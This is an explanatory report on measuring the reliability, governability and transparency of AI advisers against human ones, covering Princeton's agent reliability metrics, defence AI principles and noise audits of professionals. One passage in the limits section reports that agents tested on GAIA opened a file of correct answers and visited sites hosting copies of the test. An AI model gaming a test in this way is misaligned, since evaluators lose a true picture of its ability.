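# Measuring the reliability, governability and transparency of AI advisers against human advisers

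## Advisers, advice and the three properties

An adviser recommends a course of action to someone else, who then decides. Doctors, lawyers, financial planners and civil servants have long done this work. In the past few years, many people have begun asking the same questions of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it). Human and AI advisers rarely take the same tests. Doctors pass examinations and hold licences, while chatbot makers choose which of their systems' scores to publish.

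Comparing AI and human advisers requires properties that both can have. Reliability is how dependably an adviser gives sound advice. Governability is how far the people responsible for an adviser can direct it, correct it, stop using it and hold someone accountable for it. Transparency is how much an outsider can learn about the adviser's interests, methods, reasons and record.

### What counts as advice, and when the stakes are high

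The principal is the person or body that receives the advice and makes the decision. (In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, but here the principal keeps the decision.) Unlike advice, plain information doesn't recommend an action. A chatbot gives a patient information when it explains what a raised creatinine level means, and advice when it tells her to see a kidney specialist this week. People use chatbots for both. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, 20% said they use chatbots to help understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

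An automated decision takes effect without a person choosing whether to follow the output. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 white paper from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes a case from Idaho. The state's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities used an automated tool to allocate benefits and did not show recipients the formula. In 2016 a judge ruled that the programme arbitrarily deprived them of property and violated due process. The board was unsure whether the tool counted as AI, but the tool was clearly not an adviser. The same figure would have been advice if it had gone to a caseworker who was free to set a different one.

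People must be able to use that freedom in practice. A caseworker with two minutes per file will probably approve whatever figure appears, so what is nominally advice becomes an automated decision. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that service members will default to the machine's judgment unless they know a system's limits and recognise when they should not hand it a decision.

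Advice is high-stakes when a bad recommendation could cause a severe or irreversible loss and the principal cannot check the recommendation before acting on it. Either condition alone is less serious. A structural engineer whose software gives her a wrong load figure could face a disaster, but she can redo the calculation. Someone who has no way to judge a film recommendation risks only a wasted evening. The Defense Innovation Board looked mainly at the size of the loss. It thought that a system might need little or no assurance if no one's life, well-being or property was at risk, and much more if lives were. For advice, the principal's ability to check matters as much as the size of the loss, because the principal is the last person who can stop a mistake.

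### Who takes such advice from AI systems

Pollsters have counted patients more often than any other group. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, with 25% trying to work out what is causing their symptoms and 22% looking for information about treatments. In March, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reported that 32% of adults said they had done so in the past year. OpenAI's data, reported in TechTarget's *Which AI chatbots do patients turn to for medical advice?*, suggest a much larger total, with nearly a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asking a health question at least once a week.

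Many of these people may struggle to check the health information AI gives them. Another KFF poll, covered in TechTarget's *Healthcare cost pressures lead patients to use AI for health info*, found that 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false health information when it came from AI. Among those who used AI for health information, 19% said the cost of care was a major reason, and 18% said a major reason was having no usual source of care or being unable to get an appointment. These users may be unable to check a chatbot's answers with a doctor.

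Doctors use AI too, though the headline figures need some care. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI at work, double the share of 2023. Most of that use is documentation and summarising, which falls short of advice. Better evidence of advice-taking comes from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians sent to it between January 2024 and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, a third of the physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, and another 13.9% concerned diagnosis. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. So a highly trained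 principal often asks about exactly the matters on which she is least able to catch an error. (The company supplied the data, and three of the study's co-authors work for it.)

Lawyers, people who represent themselves in court and savers with a pension to invest can all consult the same general-purpose chatbots. A litigant who must accept or refuse a settlement offer by Friday is in much the same position as the patient, because the choice may be final and he cannot judge the advice himself.

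The available figures for officials measure AI use in general. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The number of Pentagon staff using generative AI rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to the defence official Emil Michael in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. His example was clerical: a report to Congress that would take 200 staff hours, which he wants a model to draft in five. The number of the 1.5 million who ask AI what they should do, and then do it, is unknown.

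### Where the three words come from

Defence ministries gave these words their official definitions. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (since rebranded by the Trump administration as the Department of War) adopted five principles for its AI, which the Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months developing. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2021 allied governments endorsed six principles with much the same vocabulary in NATO's AI strategy. Officials wrote these principles for machines, in and out of combat, so applying them to human advisers requires some adaptation.

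The Department of Defense considers a system reliable if it has "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergoes "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". A human adviser who met that standard would have a stated field, such as personal income tax, and someone would test her work in it when she started and throughout her career. The drafts differ on what to test. The board had proposed "safety, security, and robustness", but the department replaced robustness with effectiveness, while NATO kept robustness. The difference matters for advice because an adviser may be effective on average but not robust, for example if he changes his recommendation when a client words the question differently.

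Later US test guidance, quoted in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), uses a plainer test. The test is whether a system will "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and can be counted on to avoid unwanted behaviour, provided that people use it correctly. That proviso suits equipment better than advisers. A frightened patient who leaves out half her symptoms is arguably using her doctor incorrectly, but a good doctor expects such omissions and asks about other symptoms.

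The word closest to transparency is "traceable". Under the department's version, "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods", and methods and data sources are open to audit. The board had written "technical experts", a narrower group than the department's "relevant personnel". It chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which the United States had approved in May 2019. NATO pairs traceability with explainability and wants AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent".

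For a human adviser, traceability would mean that colleagues know where she trained and which sources she consulted, and can retrace from her notes how she reached a recommendation. The official definitions leave out the adviser's interests. Neither mentions who pays the adviser, which is often the first thing a client should ask a financial planner. They are also written chiefly for insiders, whereas transparency as defined above concerns what an outsider can learn.

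A white paper from the German defence and research sector, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), shows how traceability can help a principal. It applies the US and NATO principles to systems that support a human who remains the "final and sole decision-maker". In one scenario, a submarine crew watches a vessel that the software cannot confidently label military or civilian. The vessel is a fishing boat, and a heatmap over the image shows the crew that a harpoon pushed the label towards "military". The label alone would have given them little basis for judging the vessel.

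The Department of Defense uses "governable" to cover both the ability to detect unintended consequences and "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO's wording is similar but adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". For a human adviser, the equivalents are a supervisor who reviews his cases, an employer who can suspend him, and a professional body that can strike him off.

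Both lists separate answerability from governability, placing it under "responsible" in the American list and "responsibility and accountability" in NATO's. The Defense Innovation Board reasoned that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so people must answer for what the tools do. Governability as used here also includes answerability, because a client harmed by bad advice needs someone to hold responsible, whether the adviser was a human or an AI system. A human adviser can answer for himself, but with an AI system one first has to establish which person or company is answerable.

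Adopting a principle does not ensure that a particular system has the corresponding property. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for putting its principles into practice. GAO, which reported on the effort in October 2026, surveyed 10 officials about 10 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Military Times adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's implementation plan were still incomplete in April 2026.

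Contracts may bind suppliers more tightly. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the department's newer purchasing guidance for language models, which includes a clause that gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules. Those rules call for factual accuracy, admission of uncertainty and ideological neutrality. Buying officials can adapt the clause to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

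### How the properties come apart

An adviser can have one of the three properties and lack another, so they should be measured separately. Suppose a senior surgeon's recommendations have turned out well for twenty years, but she answers to no one, ignores new guidelines, and holds a post the hospital cannot remove her from. She is reliable but nearly ungovernable. Her patients do well until the evidence changes, and then nobody can make her change her advice.

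Suppose the makers of a symptom checker publish its code, training data, funding and every test result, including one showing that it sends a third of urgent cases home. The checker is very transparent, but no one should follow its advice. A careful buyer could discover the problem in an afternoon by reading the test results, but a patient who needs advice at night will not read them.

Governability without transparency is perhaps the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Suppose a ministry uses a language model to recommend which companies to inspect. Staff can instruct it, have the supplier retrain it, and switch it off the same day. But no one can find out why it ranks one company above another, or whether the supplier has a stake in any of them. The ministry therefore has full control over the model but cannot tell when it needs to intervene.

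That last example also shows that the properties depend on each other in practice. People with the power to correct an adviser can do little with it if they cannot see the adviser's mistakes, and publishing an error rate changes nothing if nobody can act on it.

### Trust

Trust is the principal's readiness to act on the adviser's recommendations. It can be high or low whether the three properties are present or absent. When Pew Research Center surveyed people who used chatbots for health information, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. These figures measure satisfaction, and a person whose cough cleared up by itself after useless advice could honestly give the same answer.

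Trust may also depend on the principal's circumstances. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. A chatbot does not become more accurate when its user has no doctor, so the extra trust presumably comes from the user's situation.

How much people use an adviser is also a poor guide to how much they trust it. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports rising use for health questions alongside continuing scepticism about AI companies. TechTarget cites a 2026 Gallup finding that 73% of patients would most like to get health information from their doctor, while 16% turn to AI. Some people who ask chatbots would evidently prefer another adviser but cannot get one.

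Official documents often treat trust as a goal in its own right. The Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists "warfighter trust" among the Pentagon's 2021 tenets, and the Defense Innovation Board valued explanations partly because they help people develop trust in AI. Soldiers who refuse to use a sound system do lose its benefits. But a provider can raise trust in bad advice without improving it, by giving the system a confident tone and a pleasant interface, and a human adviser can do the same by dressing well. For a principal who cannot check the advice, more trust is an improvement only if the adviser has earned it by being reliable, governable and transparent.

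## Reliability and how it is measured in AI systems

AI developers usually report accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right. But two advisers who are both right 90% of the time can differ greatly in how far a client can depend on them. Clients of a financial planner who fails only on foreign pensions can learn to take those elsewhere, while clients of a planner who fails at random never know when they need a second opinion. Accuracy scores also give harmless and ruinous errors equal weight, and developers usually calculate them by asking each question once, in one wording.

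In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. To calculate it, engineers have to define failure, fix the operating conditions and know what demands the system will face. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet do this for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases). People ask agents to do almost anything, and the websites and databases that agents use keep changing.

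The researchers, all at Princeton University, instead measure four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Consistency is whether the agent performs the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it keeps performing when irrelevant details change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is how rarely it breaks important rules, and how little harm results when it does. The researchers divide these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

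A tester could apply most of the metrics to human advisers as well as AI advisers, although an adviser, unlike an agent, only recommends actions. These metrics need only a set of cases, the adviser's responses and a reference answer for each case, against which the tester scores the advice.

### Consistency

A consistent adviser gives the same advice on the same case every time. Language models often give different advice because they generate each word partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even at zero the output can vary because of rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load.

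To measure outcome consistency, a tester puts each case to the adviser several times and records p, the share of runs in which the answer was right. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all T cases:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A case scores 1 if the adviser is always right or always wrong across repeated runs, and 0 if the runs split evenly between right and wrong. Suppose a tester puts the same three cases to two advisers, five times each.

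| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | right 5 times | right 4 times | right 0 times | 60% | 0.79 |
| Adviser B | right 3 times | right 3 times | right 3 times | 60% | 0.04 |

Adviser A's score is (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3, or about 0.79, and B scores 0.04 on every case. If the tester picks a case at random and then two of its five runs at random, exactly one will be right about 13% of the time for A and 60% for B.

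The February 2026 preprint used a faulty version of this formula. That version gave zero to any case where the runs were not unanimous, according to the team's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Adviser A would have scored 0.67. An adviser who was right four times out of five on every case would have scored zero, the same as B. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore not comparable with the published ones.

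The corrected formula still gives A the maximum score on case 3, where A was wrong all five times. The same problem appears in real results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. One agent there gets only 12.9% of tasks right, but its outcome consistency is 0.84, as high as any agent's on the page. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only the tasks that a system completes on every run. By that measure, A scores one in three and B scores zero.

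Both measures depend only on whether each answer was right, not on whether the advice stayed the same. A planner who recommends five different bad funds on five occasions scores 1 for outcome consistency, because he is wrong every time. For questions with more than two possible answers, a tester should also count how often two runs give the same recommendation.

The Markup, a news site, reported in March 2024 that New York City's chatbot for businesses told them to break the law. Rabanser and colleagues did not test the chatbot, but they describe it as giving different answers to people who asked the same question, and as overconfident when its legal guidance was wrong. They argue that repeated runs and a calibration test would have exposed both faults before release. A shopkeeper who sees only one answer cannot tell that the owner next door got a different one, but the city could have found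 the inconsistency by asking the same question twenty times. Repetition would not have caught the questions that the chatbot always got wrong, for which the city needed reference answers from a lawyer.

The Princeton consistency score has two other parts. One measures whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order, which would help an auditor retrace how an adviser reached a recommendation. The other measures whether the agent uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. Consistent use of time and money makes up a third of the score, though most clients would care much more about getting the same advice.

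### Robustness

A robust adviser keeps up the quality of its advice when wording or circumstances change in ways that should not matter. The Princeton researchers measure this as a ratio, capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

An adviser who is right on 80% of cases in their original wording and 60% after rewording scores 0.75 (60/80). The researchers calculate this ratio for rewordings, for faults in the agent's tools, and for changes of format, such as a new way of writing dates.

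GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced the rewordings by rewriting each task as a hurried user might type it. One version of a census question about Paris was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?". The instructions also let it add hedges such as "I think". A hedge is harmless in a trivia question, but it can change a medical case, as when a patient says she thinks she took two tablets instead of saying that she took two. Someone with clinical training would have to check that each rewording leaves the case unchanged before such a test is used on medical advice.

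Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss changes in individual answers. An adviser could get eighty cases right in one wording and a different eighty right in another, and still score 1. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested language models on paraphrased questions. Average accuracy across the paraphrases stayed close to accuracy on the original wording, but the share of questions a model got right in every paraphrase was lower than its original accuracy, and the share it got right in at least one was higher. The gap tended to be narrower in stronger models but was still visible even at high accuracy. The share right in every wording is more useful to a client, because his phrasing makes no difference on those questions.

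### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A client can cope with an adviser who is sometimes wrong if the adviser's confidence shows when to get a second opinion. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the adviser is right. To measure it, a tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

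Calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. Suppose an adviser claims 90% confidence on fifty cases and 60% on another fifty, and is right on 60% of each. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. The Princeton score is 1 minus the error, or 0.85.

Good calibration alone may be of little use. An adviser who is right 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but his client can't tell which answers to doubt. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer came with more confidence. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

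The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For each answer the tester takes the stated confidence c and the result y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages the squared difference:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

A lower score is better, so the Princeton researchers subtract it from 1 to make higher values better. An adviser gets the best expected score by stating her true belief, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

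Two advisers can be right equally often but differ in how useful their stated confidence is. Suppose each is right in 70 of 100 cases. The first always says he is 70% confident, while the second says 95% in the cases she gets right and 30% in those she gets wrong. His calibration error is zero and hers is 0.125, but her Brier score is 0.03 and his is 0.21, where lower is better. She is a much better adviser, because a client can act on her confident answers and seek advice elsewhere on the rest. The researchers use only the Brier score for their predictability total, which seems sensible, since a ranking by calibration would put him first.

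The researchers obtained their confidence figures by asking the agent, after each task, to rate its own answer from 0 to 100. A reviewer on PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of preprints, objected that the wording of the request can change such ratings. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated methods exist, but say that most are impractical for ordinary users of commercial models, who cannot inspect a model's internal calculations. A patient whose chatbot never states a percentage has even less information for judging its confidence.

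### The severity of errors

"Safety" in the Princeton study has a narrow meaning. An AI judge (GPT-4o again) reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent. It rates the worst violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The score is then

S = 1 − (violation rate × average severity of the violations)

Multiplying error frequency by severity has a serious weakness as a measure for high-stakes advice. An adviser who makes an error of severity 1.0 in 1% of cases scores 0.99, the same as one who makes errors of severity 0.25 in 4% of cases. Four minor errors therefore count the same as one catastrophe, which few patients would accept if the minor errors were confusing leaflets and the catastrophe was a fatal dose.

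Because averages can hide rare disasters, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, but the separate score is still an average. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst result and the average of the worst fifth of runs. In this example, the worst result differs between the two advisers, at 1.0 against 0.25. The average of the worst fifth is 0.05 for both, because that fifth includes every error either adviser made. Testers who want to catch rare severe errors therefore need to look at a much smaller fraction of cases, and they need enough cases for such errors to appear at all.

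AI judges add errors of their own. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested how consistently Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, picked the better of two options across three runs of 40 comparisons. All three runs agreed in 76.3% of cases. That was a different judge on a different task, but the result suggests that anyone who uses a model to rate the severity of bad advice should first check the model's consistency.

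### What the Princeton study found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks have short factual answers that an agent finds by browsing, reading files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also ran five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools.

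Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved greatly. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
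|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

Accuracy and reliability have different scales, so it's fairer to compare them by how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score each new model closed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro closed half of the gap in accuracy but only about a fifth of the gap in reliability. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 closed 48% of the gap in accuracy and 42% of the gap in reliability, so reliability barely lagged. The study's main finding, that reliability lags accuracy, is thus much better supported for GAIA's open-ended tasks than for τ-bench's structured ones. Much professional advice is also open-ended, which is a reason to take the GAIA result seriously.

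Consistency was weak. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on GAIA. With five runs per task, that means two randomly chosen runs of the same task gave one right answer and one wrong answer about one time in four. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.84, this happened about one time in ten. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a problem.

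Other kinds of work give higher figures. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated coding tasks under different prompts, and success was unanimous in 81% to 97% of the sets of repeated runs. An adviser's consistency in one field is probably a poor guide to its consistency in another.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, the GAIA calibration score rose from 0.71 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.75 to 0.72. The newer model's confidence matches its overall accuracy more closely but is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

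Many models still had trouble with rewording, and their scores for this on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Most models scored near 1 for coping with faulty tools, but that test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of recovery. Only about one in ten injected faults would have persisted, affecting roughly 2% of all calls. Violations were much rarer in the newest models, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

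The newest model on the dashboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the dashboard has no scores for later models, some of which may be considerably more reliable.

### Limits of the study

Neither benchmark tests professional advice. An agent that finds a population figure or rebooks a flight does not have to weigh a patient's other illnesses or notice that a client has left out his debts. The paper describes its two benchmarks as a narrow slice of what agents do. It reports results for each with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a different scaffold could change them. It also gives no consistency or calibration scores for people, whose judgements of the same case vary too.

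Errors in benchmarks can distort reliability scores. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26. Calibration was markedly better on the clean tasks, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Expert panels sometimes get reference answers wrong too, which would penalise good advisers in a test of medical or legal advice.

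An audit of the GAIA tests found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that in many cases they went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results. An AI adviser with web access could also look up the answers if it is tested on published cases.

The overall score also depends on weights that the authors chose. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that a bank would care far more about compliance and severe errors than about steady computing costs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead proposes keeping the metrics separate and having testers set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that a good score for consistency cannot make up for severe errors.

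### Whether better models make reliability redundant

A critic might say that reliability only needs to be measured for now, because it should improve if accuracy keeps rising. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can claim full confidence in every answer without being overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfectly accurate models but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as advisers A and B do. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5 gets 62.8% of tasks right and scores 0.60 for outcome consistency, while a less accurate agent gets 54.7% right and scores 0.76.

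The critic's argument gets stronger as accuracy rises, because the consistency formula sets a minimum score of (2a − 1)² for accuracy a. At 60% accuracy the minimum is 0.04, which is adviser B's score. At 90% it is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. The paper also replies that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks, so models will stay well short of perfect accuracy. That reply is less convincing for advice, because clients' questions do not become harder as models improve. An AI adviser might come close to perfect accuracy on routine tax returns, for example, and its consistency on those returns would then hardly need a separate test.

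The severity of errors would still need its own measure, because an adviser that is right 99% of the time may make its remaining errors in cases where a mistake is fatal. Robustness would also need testing, because 99% accuracy on tidy, complete questions does not guarantee 99% accuracy on the questions that frightened or hurried people type.

How much reliability is enough depends partly on who checks the output. The authors think moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, as programmers do with code suggestions. With most advice, the principal likewise makes the decision, but a patient deciding whether to go to hospital tonight usually can't test the advice as a programmer can test code by running it. Her adviser therefore needs to be nearly as reliable as a system that acts on its own.

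## How reliable human advisers are

The Princeton study scored only AI systems, so a client cannot use its results to judge whether a doctor or a financial planner would be more dependable than an AI system. Psychologists have studied the reliability of professional judgement since the 1950s, though mostly with different measures from those in the Princeton study. They have found that professionals disagree with their colleagues, and with their own earlier judgements, much more than their managers expect.

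### Noise audits

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose measuring it with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases independently.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article in Harvard Business Review, describes audits at two financial services firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and staff spent about half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four cases. Everyone at a firm took part on the same day so that word could not spread, and the organisers did not reveal that they were studying reliability. To calculate a noise index for each pair of employees, the organisers divided the difference between the pair's figures by the average of those figures. For example, assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400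 and average $800, so the index is 50%.

Executives at the two firms had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average difference was 48% among about 70 professionals at one firm and 60% among about 50 at the other. Among staff with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%, so experience had almost no effect.

The 2021 book reports an audit at an insurance company, possibly one of the same two firms. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters settling the same claim. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number of underwriters as 48. Kahneman says in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) that the policies insured financial firms against fraud and that the cases resembled the underwriters'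 everyday work. Underwriters set prices rather than advise clients, but their work is much like an adviser's because they read a file and reach a conclusion that no rule fixes in advance.

A noise audit does not need reference answers. If two underwriters price the same policy at $600 and $1,000, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the right price is. But the audit cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes. A firm whose underwriters all charged half of what they should would have a noise index of zero.

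### Separating bias from noise

With reference answers, a tester can measure both kinds of error. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book's equations to cancer radiotherapy:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

System noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is all the noise among people who do the same job. Level noise arises because some of them consistently give higher or lower answers than others. An oncologist who always draws a larger treatment area than her colleagues adds level noise. Pattern noise arises because people react differently to particular cases, as when an oncologist draws larger areas only for certain types of tumour.

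Suppose two financial planners recommend how much two clients should save each month, and the right amount for each client is $400.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | $700 | $500 | $600 |
| Planner B | $300 | $500 | $400 |

The four errors are $300, $100, −$100 and $100, so the mean squared error is 30,000. The average recommendation is $500, so the bias is $100 and its square is 10,000. The remaining 20,000 is noise. Half of that is level noise, because A's average is $100 above the group's and B's is $100 below. The other half is pattern noise, because A recommends more for client 1 than for client 2, and B does the opposite. Planner B's two errors cancel out, so his average is correct even though both his recommendations are wrong.

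Pattern noise includes occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. Tiredness and time pressure can cause it. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates for the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between the ratings was 0.61 (1 would be perfect agreement). Pathologists may be less consistent than average, since *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives typical correlations between repeated judgements of 0.73 in medicine and 0.78 across professions.

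Harsh and lenient reviewers may account for less of the disagreement than one would guess. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while differences between applications explained 24.1%. More than half of the variation remained unexplained. A funder that replaced its most eccentric reviewers would therefore gain little. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since reviewers with different expertise notice different flaws.

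### The same parts in AI advisers

Occasion noise in human advisers corresponds to variation between runs of an AI adviser, which the outcome consistency score measures. Level and pattern noise between professionals correspond to variation between models, or between versions of one model. For example, one chatbot may send more patients to hospital than another for all complaints (level noise), or two chatbots may disagree only about chest pain (pattern noise).

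A hospital that replaces forty doctors' opinions with one model's removes the variation between advisers, but any mistake the model tends to make can affect every patient. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes this as a move from idiosyncratic human error towards systematic model error. In the equation, noise falls and bias may increase, so total error could rise or fall.

Second opinions also work differently for human and AI advisers. The average of four equally noisy, independent judgements has half the noise of one, but the same bias. Wahid and colleagues point out that cancer specialists lose some of this noise reduction when they discuss a case before each has written down a recommendation. Asking one model the same question four times reduces only the variation between runs. To reduce the variation between models, a client has to ask several models, and these may share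 training data and mistakes.

### The lens model

Noise matters to a client because it makes advice less accurate, and psychologists have an equation for how much. It comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. A judge predicts an outcome from several pieces of information, called cues. A doctor, for example, might predict how long patients will live from features of their biopsy slides. The researcher fits one linear formula (a weighted sum of the cues) to the actual outcomes and another to the judge's predictions. The lens model equation connects the two:

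r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, as the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- Re is the predictability of the task, measured by how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, measured by how well a linear formula predicts her own answers.
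- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge makes good use of something the formulas miss, such as a cue that the researcher left out.

Suppose a judge weights the cues well (G = 0.9), the task is fairly predictable (Re = 0.8) and C is zero. If her consistency is 0.7, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If she applied her own rule the same way every time, her consistency would be 1 and her accuracy would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72, without her learning anything new about the task. Better weights could then raise her accuracy only to 0.8, the limit set by the task's predictability.

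*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 tasks, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The average accuracy was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80 and C at 0.05. The paper also estimated how accurate each judge's own formula would be if it replaced the judge, which is G × Re, and the average was 0.64. On average, the formulas predicted outcomes better than the judges did because they left out the judges' inconsistency.

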